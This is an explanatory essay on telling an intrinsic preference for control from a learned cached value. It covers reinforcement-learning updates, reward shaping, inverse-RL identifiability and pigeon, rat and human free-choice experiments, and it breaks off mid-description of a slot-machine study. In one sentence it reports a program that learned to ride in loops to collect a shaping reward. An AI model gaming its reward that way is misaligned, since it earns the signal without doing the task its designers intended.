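# Is control valued for itself or for the rewards it once brought? How to tell the two apart

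## What it means to value control, and how the preference could arise

People and many other animals prefer situations in which they can choose, even when choosing brings them nothing extra. Control may be rewarding in itself, or it may have led to reward so often that they learned to value it and still do when it no longer brings reward. The two accounts predict much the same behaviour most of the time, so the difference between them needs to be stated carefully.

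Suppose a person has to spend an hour gambling in one of two rooms with the same pair of slot machines, which pay the same on average but in tokens of different colours. In one room, the person picks a machine on every round. In the other, a computer alternates between the machines while the person watches. Someone who cares only about winnings should be indifferent between the rooms. An extra preference for the room with the choice is called the free-choice premium. Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, reviews a similar experiment in which a model that assigned value to control predicted people's choices better than models based only on money. Ly, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control*, cite studies in which people and animals preferred to choose even when choosing took more effort and led to no better outcome.

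Control, in what follows, is the degree to which an agent's choice among its actions changes what happens next. (An agent is anything that acts and learns, whether a person, a rat or a program.) Liljeholm measures it by instrumental divergence, which is how much the outcome probabilities of the available actions differ. For two actions with outcome probabilities T₁ and T₂, and with T* as the average of the two, the formula is

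ID = ½ Σ T₁(o) log[T₁(o)/T*(o)] + ½ Σ T₂(o) log[T₂(o)/T*(o)]

where the sums run over the possible outcomes o. If one lever always gives food and the other always gives water, the divergence is 1 bit (with logarithms to base 2). If the first lever gives food 80% of the time and water otherwise, and the second does the reverse, it falls to about 0.28 bits. If both levers give food half the time, it is zero, however varied the results look.

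The formula does not include how much anyone wants the outcomes, so food and water count as different outcomes even for a person who likes them equally at the moment. It also covers only actions available to the agent. The machines in the watching room still differ from each other, but the person there cannot act on the difference and so has no control. Ly and colleagues note that perceived control often predicts behaviour better than actual control does, so a preference for control is, strictly, a preference for situations that seem to offer it.

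### Reward, value and a single learning step

Reward is the signal that a learner treats as good in itself when it arrives, and value is the total future reward that the learner expects from a situation or action. Both terms come from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from reward which actions to take. The standard textbook is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

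*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) rejects the division between "external" rewards such as food and "internal" ones such as the pleasure of choosing, because an animal's own brain generates every reward signal it receives, including the one for food. It is not clear what serves as the reward signal in people, and *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) treats it as an open question whether anything does.

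Value has to come from somewhere, and the cheapest way to get it is to keep a running estimate and correct it after each experience. The usual correction is the temporal-difference update:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The agent is in situation s, and s′ is the situation that comes next. V(s) is the stored estimate of the value of s, and the arrow means that the expression on the right replaces it. The agent receives reward r on the way from s to s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, which is what the agent got, plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before. Mirolli, Santucci and Baldassarre (2013) describe how closely brief bursts of activity in dopamine neurons match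 this error.

For a child, being allowed to choose (s) might usually lead to having what she wanted (s′). Suppose V(s) is 2, V(s′) is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. Nothing pleasant happens at the moment of choosing, so r is 0. The prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, and the new value of being allowed to choose is 2 + 0.1 × 7 = 2.7. Each repetition closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 9, so after twenty repetitions the value is about 8.15. The child now places a high value on being allowed to choose, although no reward has ever arrived at the moment of choosing.

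This is model-free learning, and the 8.15 is a cached value, which the agent stores and later uses without working out again what the action will lead to. Gershman, Markman and Otto, in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, compare the store to a look-up table. The table doesn't record which outcomes produced a number, so the entry in the child's learning system would not show whether it came from toys or praise.

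An agent can also learn from a cached value. If a corridor leads to the place where the child may choose, the same update applies one step earlier, with 8.15 as V(s′). The corridor's value starts at zero and rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 8.15, or about 0.73, on the first pass. The chance to choose has become a conditioned reinforcer, a once-neutral event that is now rewarding because reward repeatedly followed it. An agent can therefore learn new behaviour that leads to a choice, even when no other reward is present.

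Model-based planning arrives at values differently. The agent keeps a model of what its actions lead to and computes their worth when it needs to decide:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′)[r(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to s′. r(s′) is the expected reward there, and "max" means the agent is assumed to take the best next action a′. A planner that learns that an outcome has gone bad can change its behaviour at once. Gershman and colleagues describe a classic demonstration in which Adams (1982) trained rats to press a lever for sucrose, then separately paired the sucrose with illness. In a test without sucrose, the rats stopped pressing the lever, even though pressing it had never been followed by illness. Rats with much longer training kept pressing, as they would if they were relying on a cached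 value. Kool et al. (2018) note that planning is more flexible but takes more time and computation than looking up a cached value.

The two methods can also work together. In DYNA, a design that Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, the agent acts only on cached values, but between actions it uses its model to simulate experiences and updates the cached values as if those experiences were real. In four experiments with people, Gershman and colleagues found that choices fit this design better than the standard account, in which the two systems compete, though they allowed that other versions of that account might fit as well. A person could therefore come to hold a cached value for control partly by thinking about what control is good for.

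### Three routes to the same preference

Suppose the child, now grown, faces the two gambling rooms, and both lead to winnings worth 5 one step later. The correct value of each room is then 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

A cached value would produce the free-choice premium if the room with the choice resembles earlier occasions for choosing closely enough to take on their value of 8.15. The watching room is valued at 4.5, so the premium is 3.65. The premium is a mistake in the sense that nothing in this casino justifies it, and it should shrink with experience. One visit lowers the choice room's value from 8.15 to about 7.79, and after twenty visits the premium is only 0.44. This holds only if she learns from the casino alone. If choosing keeps bringing rewards everywhere else in her life, those occasions may keep raising the value.

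An intrinsic bonus is a reward that the agent receives for having or using control, whatever the outcome, and it is included in r in the update. If the gambler receives a bonus of 1 every time she gets to choose, the value of the room with the choice settles at 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. The premium is then 1, and it stays at 1 after a thousand visits because she receives the bonus each time. Her learning system caches this value too, so finding a high cached value for control does not rule out a bonus. The two explanations differ in whether r contains a term for control or the value rests entirely on other rewards that control once led to.

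She might also prefer the room because she has correctly worked out that control will be useful. Liljeholm explains why with an example about food and water. In one pair of levers, one lever gives food and the other gives water, while in the second pair both levers give food or water at random. Food and water are worth 1 each at first, but whichever the agent gets first drops to 0 on the next round and the other rises to 2. Over two rounds, ignoring discounting, the levers that differ are worth 1 + 2 = 3, because the agent can switch to what it now wants. The random levers are worth 1 + 1 = 2 on average. On the first round alone the two pairs are worth the same, so an agent that considered only its current wants would have no reason to prefer either.

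The planner in this example gets no reward for control, because r contains only food and water. It also doesn't rely on a value learned from earlier choices. It could make the calculation the first time it faced the levers, given an accurate account of how they work and how its wants will shift. If the planner learns that its wants will stay fixed, it immediately values the two pairs of levers equally again. An agent with an intrinsic bonus for control would still prefer the levers that differ, and one with a cached value would prefer them until enough disappointing experience had lowered that value.

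A gambler in the casino may have an ordinary financial reason to want the choice, which is easy to overlook. She may suspect that one machine secretly pays better, or expect to tire of blue tokens. Neither would show that she values control for itself or that her past is misleading her. All three explanations may be true of the same person at once, in which case the question is how much of the premium each accounts for.

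### From secondary reinforcement to effectance

Psychologists argued over a version of this question long before anyone wrote down the update. Clark Hull, whose drive theory was among the most influential of the last century, traced reinforcement to the relief of a few bodily needs: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. As Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) recount in *A History of Human Motivation Theories*, Hull held that whatever regularly accompanies such relief can become a secondary reinforcer. B. F. Skinner, who had no interest in drives, spoke of conditioned reinforcers and gave money as the prime example; the gambler's tokens are another. On either view, an animal likes to make things happen because doing so has brought it food or safety. But Hull added that a secondary reinforcer loses its power unless the original reward accompanies it again from time to time. The fall from 8.15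 towards 4.5 in the gambler example illustrates this loss.

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Gordon Allport (1937) argued that what begins as a means can become an end and persist without support from its origin. One of his examples is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for it after becoming a wealthy banker. Another is a good workman who cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when high standards cost him money. Allport called the tie between such a motive and its source "historical, not functional". He credited Robert Woodworth with an earlier version of the idea from 1918, in which the mechanisms that serve a drive become drives themselves.

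If Allport was right, there is a third possibility besides a bonus and a cached value. A motive could be learned and then stop depending on experience, which in the terms used here would mean that learning had altered r as well as V. His evidence does not show this. The sailor and the workman are illustrations, and nobody checked what else they still got from the sea or the work. His animal cases are better documented, but they mostly show persistence for a while, which a slowly fading cached value would also produce. Rats kept taking a long path to a goal after they had learned a shorter one, but only for a time. In another study, an experimenter twice painted rats' ears with an irritant, and the rats were still making extra cleaning movements a month after the experiment began. Allport himself remarked that this study left open whether the habit was permanent.

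Allport also conceded a point to William McDougall, who had asked why walking and dressing do not become passions, though everyone practises them to perfection. Allport answered that only skills not yet mastered have driving force. That restriction does not fit well with a liking for control as such, since picking a slot machine is hardly a skill that people are working to master.

Experiments in which animals explored and tinkered without reward strengthened the case against Hull. Rats crossed an electrified grid to reach unfamiliar parts of a maze, and fed rats preferred exploring to returning to the nest. Rhesus monkeys solved problems just for the chance to look around or handle something new. Harry Harlow, who studied them, introduced the term "intrinsic motivation" in 1950. Defenders of drive theory replied that exploration often leads to food and so becomes a secondary reinforcer.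 Ryan and colleagues give the two objections that prevailed: young animals explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring brings rewards, and the urge to explore is slow to extinguish when no food follows.

In *Motivation reconsidered* (1959), Robert White proposed an inborn "effectance" motive, a satisfaction in producing effects and developing one's capacities, which appears in curiosity, play and exploration. This idea is the precursor of the intrinsic bonus.

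White's conclusion was reasonable for exploration, but it does not carry over to the free-choice premium without further evidence. The gambler gets nothing new by picking the machine herself, unlike a monkey at a window, which gets something new to look at. The argument from slow extinction is also weaker for choice in adults, because choosing keeps bringing rewards in ordinary life, and those rewards would keep a secondary reinforcer from fading.

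### Why "intrinsic" depends on the timescale

If a liking for control is inborn, the obvious explanation is that animals that sought control ate better or escaped danger more often, and so left more offspring. On this account, an individual animal values control for itself, although the preference evolved because control brought other benefits.

Singh, Lewis and Barto made the idea precise by separating reward from fitness, a score that stands in for reproductive success. Their computer simulations run one search inside another. In the inner search, an agent learns values during its lifetime from its reward function, the rule that assigns reward to situations. The outer search, which represents evolution, compares thousands of reward functions and keeps the one whose agents end up fittest across a range of environments. In one simulation, fitness depended only on being fed, but a thirsty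 agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best food-only reward also penalised thirst, although water added nothing to fitness directly.

A second simulation comes closer to control. Food was inside closed boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one condition, there was no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best reward function in that condition gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so agents learned to open boxes during the foodless half of their lives and could already do it when food appeared. An observer who saw only that first half would have said that the agents opened boxes for its own sake, and in terms of the agents' own rewards, that would have been correct.

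The simulations show that selection can favour such a reward, but not that it favours a reward for control in general. The researchers let reward depend only on hunger and the state of the boxes, so the closest the search could come was a reward for opening boxes. Liljeholm argues that control in general may have acquired intrinsic value because it is essential to gaining reward over the long run. An agent's wants keep changing, and high instrumental divergence lets it get whatever it currently wants.

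One objection to an inborn bonus is that if control brings rewards in nearly every environment, nearly every individual can learn to value it, so selection need not build the preference in. But learning may be too slow, or the learner too limited. In a further experiment by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a planning agent searched for worms using a wrong model of where they appear. When rewarded only for eating, it got stuck and caught about 1 worm in 10,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random caught 61. With an added reward for doing what it had not done lately, the planning agent caught 409. A planner with a perfect model would not have needed the added reward. Similarly, an inborn bonus for control is presumably useful to the extent that an animal cannot work out for itself when control will matter.

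Selection might also have given control a high starting value without changing the reward. The preference would then be inborn, but in the update it would be a large initial V(s) rather than an intrinsic bonus. Where control earns nothing, experience would reduce that value like any other cached value. Singh and colleagues make this point about starting values in general and contrast them with intrinsic rewards in the psychologists' sense, which last as long as the reward for food does. An inborn preference is therefore not enough to show that control is a reward.

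Singh and colleagues conclude that, over evolutionary time, intrinsic and extrinsic reward differ only in degree. Sex bears more directly on reproductive success than childhood play does, but both only predict it. The distinction is much clearer within one lifetime. If selection put a reward for control into an animal's reward function, r, the animal values control for itself, even though that reward exists only because control helped its ancestors reproduce. If r contains no such reward, and the animal seeks control because choosing has tended to end well for it, its preference comes from its own experience and should change as that experience changes.

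## Why observed choices alone do not settle the question

An observer in the casino lobby sees only which room the gambler enters. Models of learning usually turn values into choices with the softmax rule, which for two rooms is

P(choice room) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(V_c − V_w)/λ])

V_c and V_w are the values she puts on entering the room with the choice and the watching room, and λ sets how noisy her decisions are. If she enters the room with the choice 82% of the time and λ is 0.2, the observer can work backwards to a gap of 0.3 between the values. That gap adds together the three sources of the premium:

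V_c − V_w = b + u + e

Here b is the intrinsic bonus, u is how much more she will actually get in other rewards from the room with the choice, and e is the error remaining in her cached values. Her choices reveal only the sum of the three. She would choose the same door equally often with a bonus of 0.3, a remaining error of 0.3, or a correct belief that the room with the choice will earn her 0.3 more.

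The value of b is not identifiable from the lobby, meaning that different values of b can predict the same data there. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count non-identifiability among the basic problems of structural econometrics and inverse reinforcement learning, two fields that infer preferences from behaviour. Researchers in the second field try to recover an agent's reward from its actions. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that the same confusion of reward with value can arise in AI systems that learn a reward from people's choices.

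### A bonus that cancels out

Some rewards for control have no lasting effect on behaviour, and mathematicians can identify exactly which ones. This result comes from work on shaping, the practice of giving a learner extra rewards for steps towards a goal. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) trace the practice to Skinner's work with animals. Shaping can go wrong, as when a program learning to ride a bicycle to a destination rode in a loop instead, because the loop let it collect the extra reward repeatedly.

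Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that avoids this. Give every situation s a score Φ(s), its potential, and add the discounted change in the score to the ordinary reward R:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. To see why it is harmless, suppose the agent passes through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Discounted back to the start, the extra rewards add up to

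[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and all later ones cancel, because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends on where the agent starts, not on its actions. The value of every action in a situation therefore falls by the same amount, Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change.

In the casino, suppose Φ is 1 in the room with the choice and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 0.9. The gambler receives 0.9 when she enters that room and loses 1 when she leaves it a step later. Discounted back to the lobby, the loss is worth −0.9, so it cancels the gain. She enjoys gaining control and minds losing it, but once she has learned what both are like, she has no preference between the rooms.

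In a more extreme case, Φ is set equal to the agent's correct values. The new reward, r + γV(s′) − V(s), is then the prediction error from the temporal-difference update, and every situation has a value of zero. The old values are now part of the reward, but the best behaviour does not change.

Ng and his colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other reward added to transitions is guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged. A plain bonus, which the gambler receives whenever she is in the room with the choice and which is never subtracted later, is not potential-based. She would go on choosing that room even if the watching room paid slightly more. An observer who knows the payoffs are equal can therefore detect a plain bonus, given enough time, unless she receives it everywhere. Adding a constant to every reward changes no choice in an environment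 that never ends, so her choices can reveal a taste for control only if some situations offer control and others do not.

### Two gamblers with identical behaviour

A potential-based bonus can still affect choices for a while, because the gambler has to learn that leaving brings a loss. Wiewiora (2011) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, first published in 2003, that the bonus affects learning in the same way as a change in the learner's initial Q-values, its starting estimates of what each action is worth.

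Suppose two gamblers, Ana and Ben, both learn by Q-learning, a form of the temporal-difference update that stores a value for each action in each situation. Ana receives the potential-based bonus, and her stored values all start at 0. Ben receives no bonus, but his stored values start at Φ, so he begins with a value of 1 for each machine in the room with the choice. Both have a learning rate of 0.1 and know that winnings worth 5 come one step after either room.

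When Ana and Ben first enter the room with the choice, Ana gets 0.9 and expects nothing further, so her prediction error is 0.9. Ben gets nothing but now expects 1, worth 0.9 after discounting, so his error is also 0.9. Both raise the value of going through that door by 0.09. When they pick a machine and leave, Ana's error is −1 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 3.5 and Ben's is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5. Both raise the value of that machine by 0.35, which brings Ana's to 0.35 and Ben's to 1.35.

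Wiewiora proved that after the same experiences, Ana and Ben always make the same updates, and their stored values always differ by exactly Φ. This difference is the same for every action in a given situation, so it doesn't affect any choice rule that depends only on the gaps between action values. Such rules include softmax, always taking the action with the highest stored value, and taking that action with occasional random exceptions.

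Ana values control intrinsically, meaning that her reward contains a term for gaining and losing it. Ben has only a stored value. Their choices and prediction errors are the same, so an observer who recorded all of them could not tell which person was which. Both would also lose their preference for the room with the choice at the same rate, so a fading preference does not prove that reward contains no term for control. It does rule out a constant plain bonus, if the experiment is long enough.

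*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* objects that the equivalence holds only if the two learners go through the same sequence of experiences, which is unrealistic.

The point that this 2025 paper raises matters less to an observer than it might seem, because Ana and Ben have the same choice probabilities at the start and after any shared history. Chance may send them different ways, but any given history is as likely for Ana as for Ben. Their choice probabilities would differ if they went home whenever their best option fell below some fixed value, because Ben's values are higher. The equivalence also requires Ana's loss to match her gain exactly, and there is no obvious reason why a person's feelings should do that. If she lost only 0.9 on leaving, a lasting preference of 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09 would remain, though it would be very hard to see in noisy choices.

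### What other environments and discount rates can reveal

Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could work out what a controller was optimising by watching it act optimally. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, answered a version of this question for agents that follow a softmax rule. They assumed an observer who knows the agent's exact choice probabilities π(a|s) and exactly how the environment works. Even then, the observer can pick any values v at all, and there will be exactly one reward that fits both those values and the behaviour:

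r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′)v(s′)

With 10 situations and 2 actions in each, there are 20 rewards to infer from observed choices. The two choice probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so behaviour provides only 10 independent numbers, and 10 of the rewards could take any value.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for softmax choosers in a fixed environment, all of this ambiguity comes from potential-based shaping and from moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's average reward the same. Ana and Ben are therefore an example of the main difficulty. An agent that never makes mistakes is even harder to interpret, because its choices show which option is best but not by how much.

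Econometricians often resolve this ambiguity by adding an assumption. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) describes Magnac and Thesmar's approach, in which the researcher treats the reward of one "anchor" action as known in every situation. In the casino, the anchor might be leaving the room. But Ana and Ben differ precisely in whether leaving the room that offers a choice feels like a loss, so the researcher would be assuming the answer.

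Another way is to observe choices under the same reward but in different conditions. Cao and colleagues proved that two discount factors, or two sufficiently different environments, can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant. Suppose Ana becomes less patient and her discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.5, but she feels the same about gaining and losing control. From the lobby, the bonus is now worth 0.9 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.4, so she has a lasting preference for the room with the choice. Ben's preference still fades to nothing. But an experimenter cannot easily change a person's patience, and comparing patient people with impatient ones works only if they have the same reward.

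Observing Ana in a new environment with the same discount factor would not reveal her reward. The theorem of Cao and his co-authors covers rewards that depend on the situation and the action, whereas hers depends on the change from one situation to the next. Potential-based shaping of that kind leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment. For rewards that the theorem covers, *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments are not different enough to identify the true reward if one potential in the first and another in the second would turn it into the same false reward.

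Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition researchers can check by calculating the rank of a matrix. When only the discount factor differs, the matrix contains the differences between the actions' outcome probabilities. Its rank must be one less than the number of situations, which means the actions must change what happens next in enough independent ways. If instrumental divergence is zero everywhere, every entry is zero, and changing the discount factor gives no further information about the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the agent then never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later.

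Rolland and colleagues also proved that if part of the environment, such as the weather, changes independently of what the agent does, the full reward cannot be identified from any number of agents. So in an experiment on control, if a computer's schedule decides when a person gets to choose, we cannot tell from her actions how much she likes those occasions, because she cannot bring them about. To find out, the experiment has to let her pick between having a choice and not having one.

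Some environments are also more informative than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds with the same reward features but different layouts. Behaviour in one layout is compatible with strictly more rewards than behaviour in the other, so a reward learned from the less informative layout may fail when the layout changes. Skalse and Abate proved that, in the general case, a reward that fitted the old behaviour perfectly can be as wrong as their measure allows after even a slight change in the environment or the discount factor.

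That is a worst case over every mathematically possible reward, most of which a psychologist would find absurd. A researcher who assumes that reward is money plus a fixed bonus for control has only a couple of numbers to estimate, and Rolland and colleagues show that a shorter list of features makes identification easier. But the estimate can be wrong if the list omits a relevant feature. For example, if the gambler also dislikes being a spectator, a researcher whose model leaves this out might mistake her dislike for a bonus for control.

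### Why the observer needs a theory of learning

These identification theorems assume that the agent already acts as well as its noise allows, given its reward. A gambler who acts on an outdated cached value violates this assumption. Her behaviour depends on both her reward and how she gets from reward to action, and the observer cannot see either of these.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call any procedure that turns a reward into behaviour a "planner", however foolish the procedure. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. The gambler might find whatever she does rewarding and always take the most rewarding action. She might find everything she does unpleasant and always take the worst action available. Or she might have no rewards and just behave this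 way. Watching her in more environments cannot rule these out. Preferring simple explanations does not help much either, since reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the original.

Our reasons for rejecting the idea that the gambler seeks out what she dislikes come from other knowledge about people. Telling a bonus from a cached value requires a narrower assumption, that cached values move towards the rewards that actually arrive and do so at a roughly known speed. The match between dopamine activity and prediction errors supports the assumption that cached values move this way, but their speed is harder to establish.

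### How long an outdated value can last

Suppose that choosing used to pay 0.8 and not choosing paid 0.5, and that both now pay 0.5. A gambler whose cached values matched the old payoffs starts with a gap of 0.3, and after n visits to the room with the choice it has shrunk to

0.3 × (1 − α)ⁿ

With a learning rate of 0.1, the gap falls to about 0.04 after 20 visits, while an intrinsic bonus of 0.3 stays the same. A fairly short experiment would easily tell the two apart.

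With a learning rate of 0.01, 62% of the gap remains after 48 visits, or about 0.19. Under the softmax rule with λ at 0.2, this gambler would now enter the room with the choice about 72% of the time, compared with 82% for a gambler with the bonus. Telling the two rates apart by the usual statistical standards would take about 270 decisions from each kind of gambler, so a researcher running a short experiment could easily mistake a slow cache for a bonus.

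A lifetime of experience could make learning slower still. Rawat and Rust give the conditions under which Q-learning is sure to reach the correct values, including that the learning rate must shrink towards zero, though not too quickly. A rate of 1 divided by the number of visits so far meets this condition and makes the stored value a plain average of everything the learner has received. If the gambler's average already included 1,000 earlier occasions, 95% of the gap would remain after 48 new visits, and halving it would take 1,000. It is doubtful that people average this way, since they would be very slow to notice that the world had changed.

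The gambler corrects her error more slowly if she undervalues the room with the choice than if she overvalues it. If choosing used to pay only 0.2, she starts with a gap of −0.3 and enters that room 18% of the time. At first, she gets less than a quarter as many chances to discover her mistake as someone who overvalues the room by the same amount.

Partial fading is ambiguous too. A gap that falls from 0.3 to 0.19 over 48 visits could come from a single slow cache, or from a lasting bonus of 0.19 plus a fast cache that has already disappeared. After about 230 visits, the slow cache would be down to 0.03 and the lasting bonus would still be 0.19, but few people will play a dull game for that long. It is often more practical to change something so that the two explanations predict different results sooner.

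The table gives the predictions for each explanation acting alone, assuming a simple, constant bonus. "Control becomes useless" refers to a revaluation test in which choices still affect which outcome arrives, but the learner finds out, before any new direct experience, that the outcomes are now worth the same and will stay that way.

| Change | Intrinsic bonus | Cached value | Present planning |
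|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs are equalized | The premium stays | The premium fades with experience, at a speed set by the learning rate | The premium disappears once the learner knows the payoffs are equal, unless control may be useful later |
| History is reversed, so that choosing used to pay less | The learner still prefers to choose | The learner prefers not to choose, until new experience corrects the value | Only current prospects count, and history matters only as evidence about them |
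| Control becomes useless | The premium stays, because choices still change what happens | The premium stays at first and fades with direct experience | The premium disappears at once |
| The setting is new | The premium appears as soon as the learner recognises that it has control | The premium appears only if the setting resembles ones where choosing paid | The premium appears only if the learner expects control to be useful there |
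| The learner has no relevant history | The premium is there from the start | There is no premium, unless the learner was born with a high starting value, which would then fade | There is no premium, unless the learner can work out that control will be useful |

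## Measuring a preference for control with payoffs held equal

An experimenter can try to remove any real advantage in other rewards (u) by giving both rooms the same payoffs. If people still prefer the room with the choice, that preference must come from a bonus for control (b) or an outdated cached value (e). Equal payoffs are hard to arrange, and some influential experiments did not fully achieve them.

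### Free and forced choice in rats and pigeons

Most of these experiments have two stages. In the first, the subject picks either a free option, which leads to a second stage with several actions to choose from, or a forced option, which leads to one with a single action. Reward comes at the end and is meant to be equal for both options, so the main measure is how often the subject picks the free one.

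Voss and Homzie popularised this design in 1970 with rats. One path through their maze offered a choice of routes, while another led directly to the same outcome. The rats preferred the path with the choice, and Voss and Homzie concluded that choice has intrinsic value. Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023) consider that conclusion open to debate in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*. One problem is that a forked path also gives rats more to explore, and rats like exploring.

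Charles Catania's pigeon experiments allowed tighter experimental control. A pigeon faces two white keys, and pecking either one occasionally opens that key's second stage, where further pecks can earn food. The two keys open their second stages equally often. If the pigeon pecks one key more in the first stage, it prefers what that key leads to. Second-stage pecking would be a poor measure of preference because it depends on how the food has to be earned.

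In the first of these experiments, Catania (1975, *Freedom and knowledge*) found that pigeons preferred free to forced choice. They also preferred informative lights to uninformative ones, so a fair test of choice has to give both sides the same information. Catania and Sagvolden (1980, *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*) did this by giving each side four keys in its second stage. Only green keys could produce food. The free side had three green keys and one red, and the forced side had one green and three red, so both sides had the same number of keys, the same colours and the same amount of information. The pigeons consistently preferred the free side, and the strength of their preference did not depend systematically on how fast they pecked in the second stage.

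The free side still had more keys that signalled food, which might explain the preference for it. Catania, de Souza and Ono (2005) reply in *Free-choice preference when one alternative is rarely or never chosen* that the preference does not reliably grow as keys are added, although it should if pigeons were simply counting signals of food. They think the same finding counts against a learned preference for having alternatives. That seems less convincing if a second option provides most of the benefit, because a learner would then have little reason to value a third.

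Their own experiment tested whether an option matters if nobody uses it. They compare the situation to that of a diner who nearly always orders seafood but might still prefer a restaurant that also serves meat. A green key delivered food after 20 seconds, a yellow key after 40 seconds, and a red key never. The free side offered green and yellow, and the forced side offered green and red. Since the second stage ended with the first food delivery, the pigeons pecked green almost exclusively on both sides, and all their food came from it. Effort, waiting time and food were therefore about equal on the two sides. All five pigeons shifted towards the free side, though the shift was slight in two and did not last in a third.

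The effect was small. A typical bird might direct 52.5% of its first-stage pecks at the free side, about as expected if that side delivered 52.5 rewards an hour and the other 47.5. An effect this small is easy to confuse with a bias. The researchers left out one pilot bird's data partly because the bird preferred the left key so strongly that this preference hid everything else.

*The freedom to choose may be an artifact of a preference* (2026) examines this problem. A bird that likes to peck in one particular place can do so whenever it has the choice, but a forced option may require it to peck somewhere else. Of 11 pigeons, three significantly preferred the free option, seven were roughly indifferent and one preferred having no choice. Two of the three that preferred choice also strongly favoured one location. These results suggest that the preference for choice in pigeons is less general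 than the earlier experiments implied. However, a preference for location doesn't explain all the earlier results, because Catania and Sagvolden placed the odd-coloured key both where birds pecked a lot and where they pecked little, and the birds still preferred free choice.

### Ruling out curiosity and variety in people

Munuera and colleagues gave 58 people a similar task. In the free option, people chose between two abstract images, each with a fixed probability of paying out. In the forced option, they had to take an image the computer picked. They practised both options equally often and knew the odds would stay the same in the test.

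When every image paid half the time, people chose the free option on 65% of trials. In another block, the forced image always paid, while one of the free images always paid and the other never did. The free option could not pay more than the forced one, and it paid nothing if the person picked the wrong image. People still chose it 66% of the time, and they won on 98.9% of free trials and 100% of forced ones.

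Curiosity is unlikely to explain that result, since people already knew which image paid and kept picking it. Most also didn't use the variety on offer. In a later experiment with 36 people, the computer picked at random between two images in the forced option, which made it at least as varied as the free one. People still chose the free option 69% of the time, compared with 68% when the forced image was always the same.

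The preference for free choice could also come from errors in estimating payoffs. Suppose two images each pay half the time, and a learner's estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points in either direction. The higher of the two estimates then averages about 56%. A learner who values the free option by its better-looking image will overrate it, while the estimate for a single forced image will be right on average. This error should disappear when one image always pays and the other never does, but the preference was just as strong in that case.

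People may still prefer control more because they dislike being told what to do than because they value choosing. An experiment can avoid this problem by letting people choose under both options and varying how much their choices matter.

### Rooms in which choosing changes more

*Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control* (Mistry and Liljeholm, 2016) took this approach with 24 students and four imaginary slot machines. Two machines gave a green token 70% of the time and a red one 30%. The other two gave a blue token 70% of the time and a red one 30%. At the start of each block, the student picked one of two rooms, each with two machines, and played six rounds there.

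A room with two machines of the same kind has zero instrumental divergence, because it makes no difference which one the student plays. In a room with one machine of each kind, the outcome probabilities for green, red and blue are P₁ = [0.7, 0.3, 0] and P₂ = [0, 0.3, 0.7], and their average is P* = [0.35, 0.3, 0.35]. The divergence is then

ID = ½(0.7 × log₂[0.7/0.35] + 0.3 × log₂[0.3/0.3]) + ½(0.3 × log₂[0.3/0.3] + 0.7 × log₂[0.7/0.35])

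= 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.7 bits

Red adds nothing because both machines give it equally often, and an outcome with zero probability counts as zero.

Before gambling, the students practised on each machine until they could state its odds to within 0.2. In 12 of the 36 blocks, the rooms differed in divergence but not in expected payoff. Green and blue tokens were worth $2 and red ones $1, so every machine paid $1.70 on average. Every machine also had an entropy of 0.88 bits, which measures how unpredictable its outcomes are.

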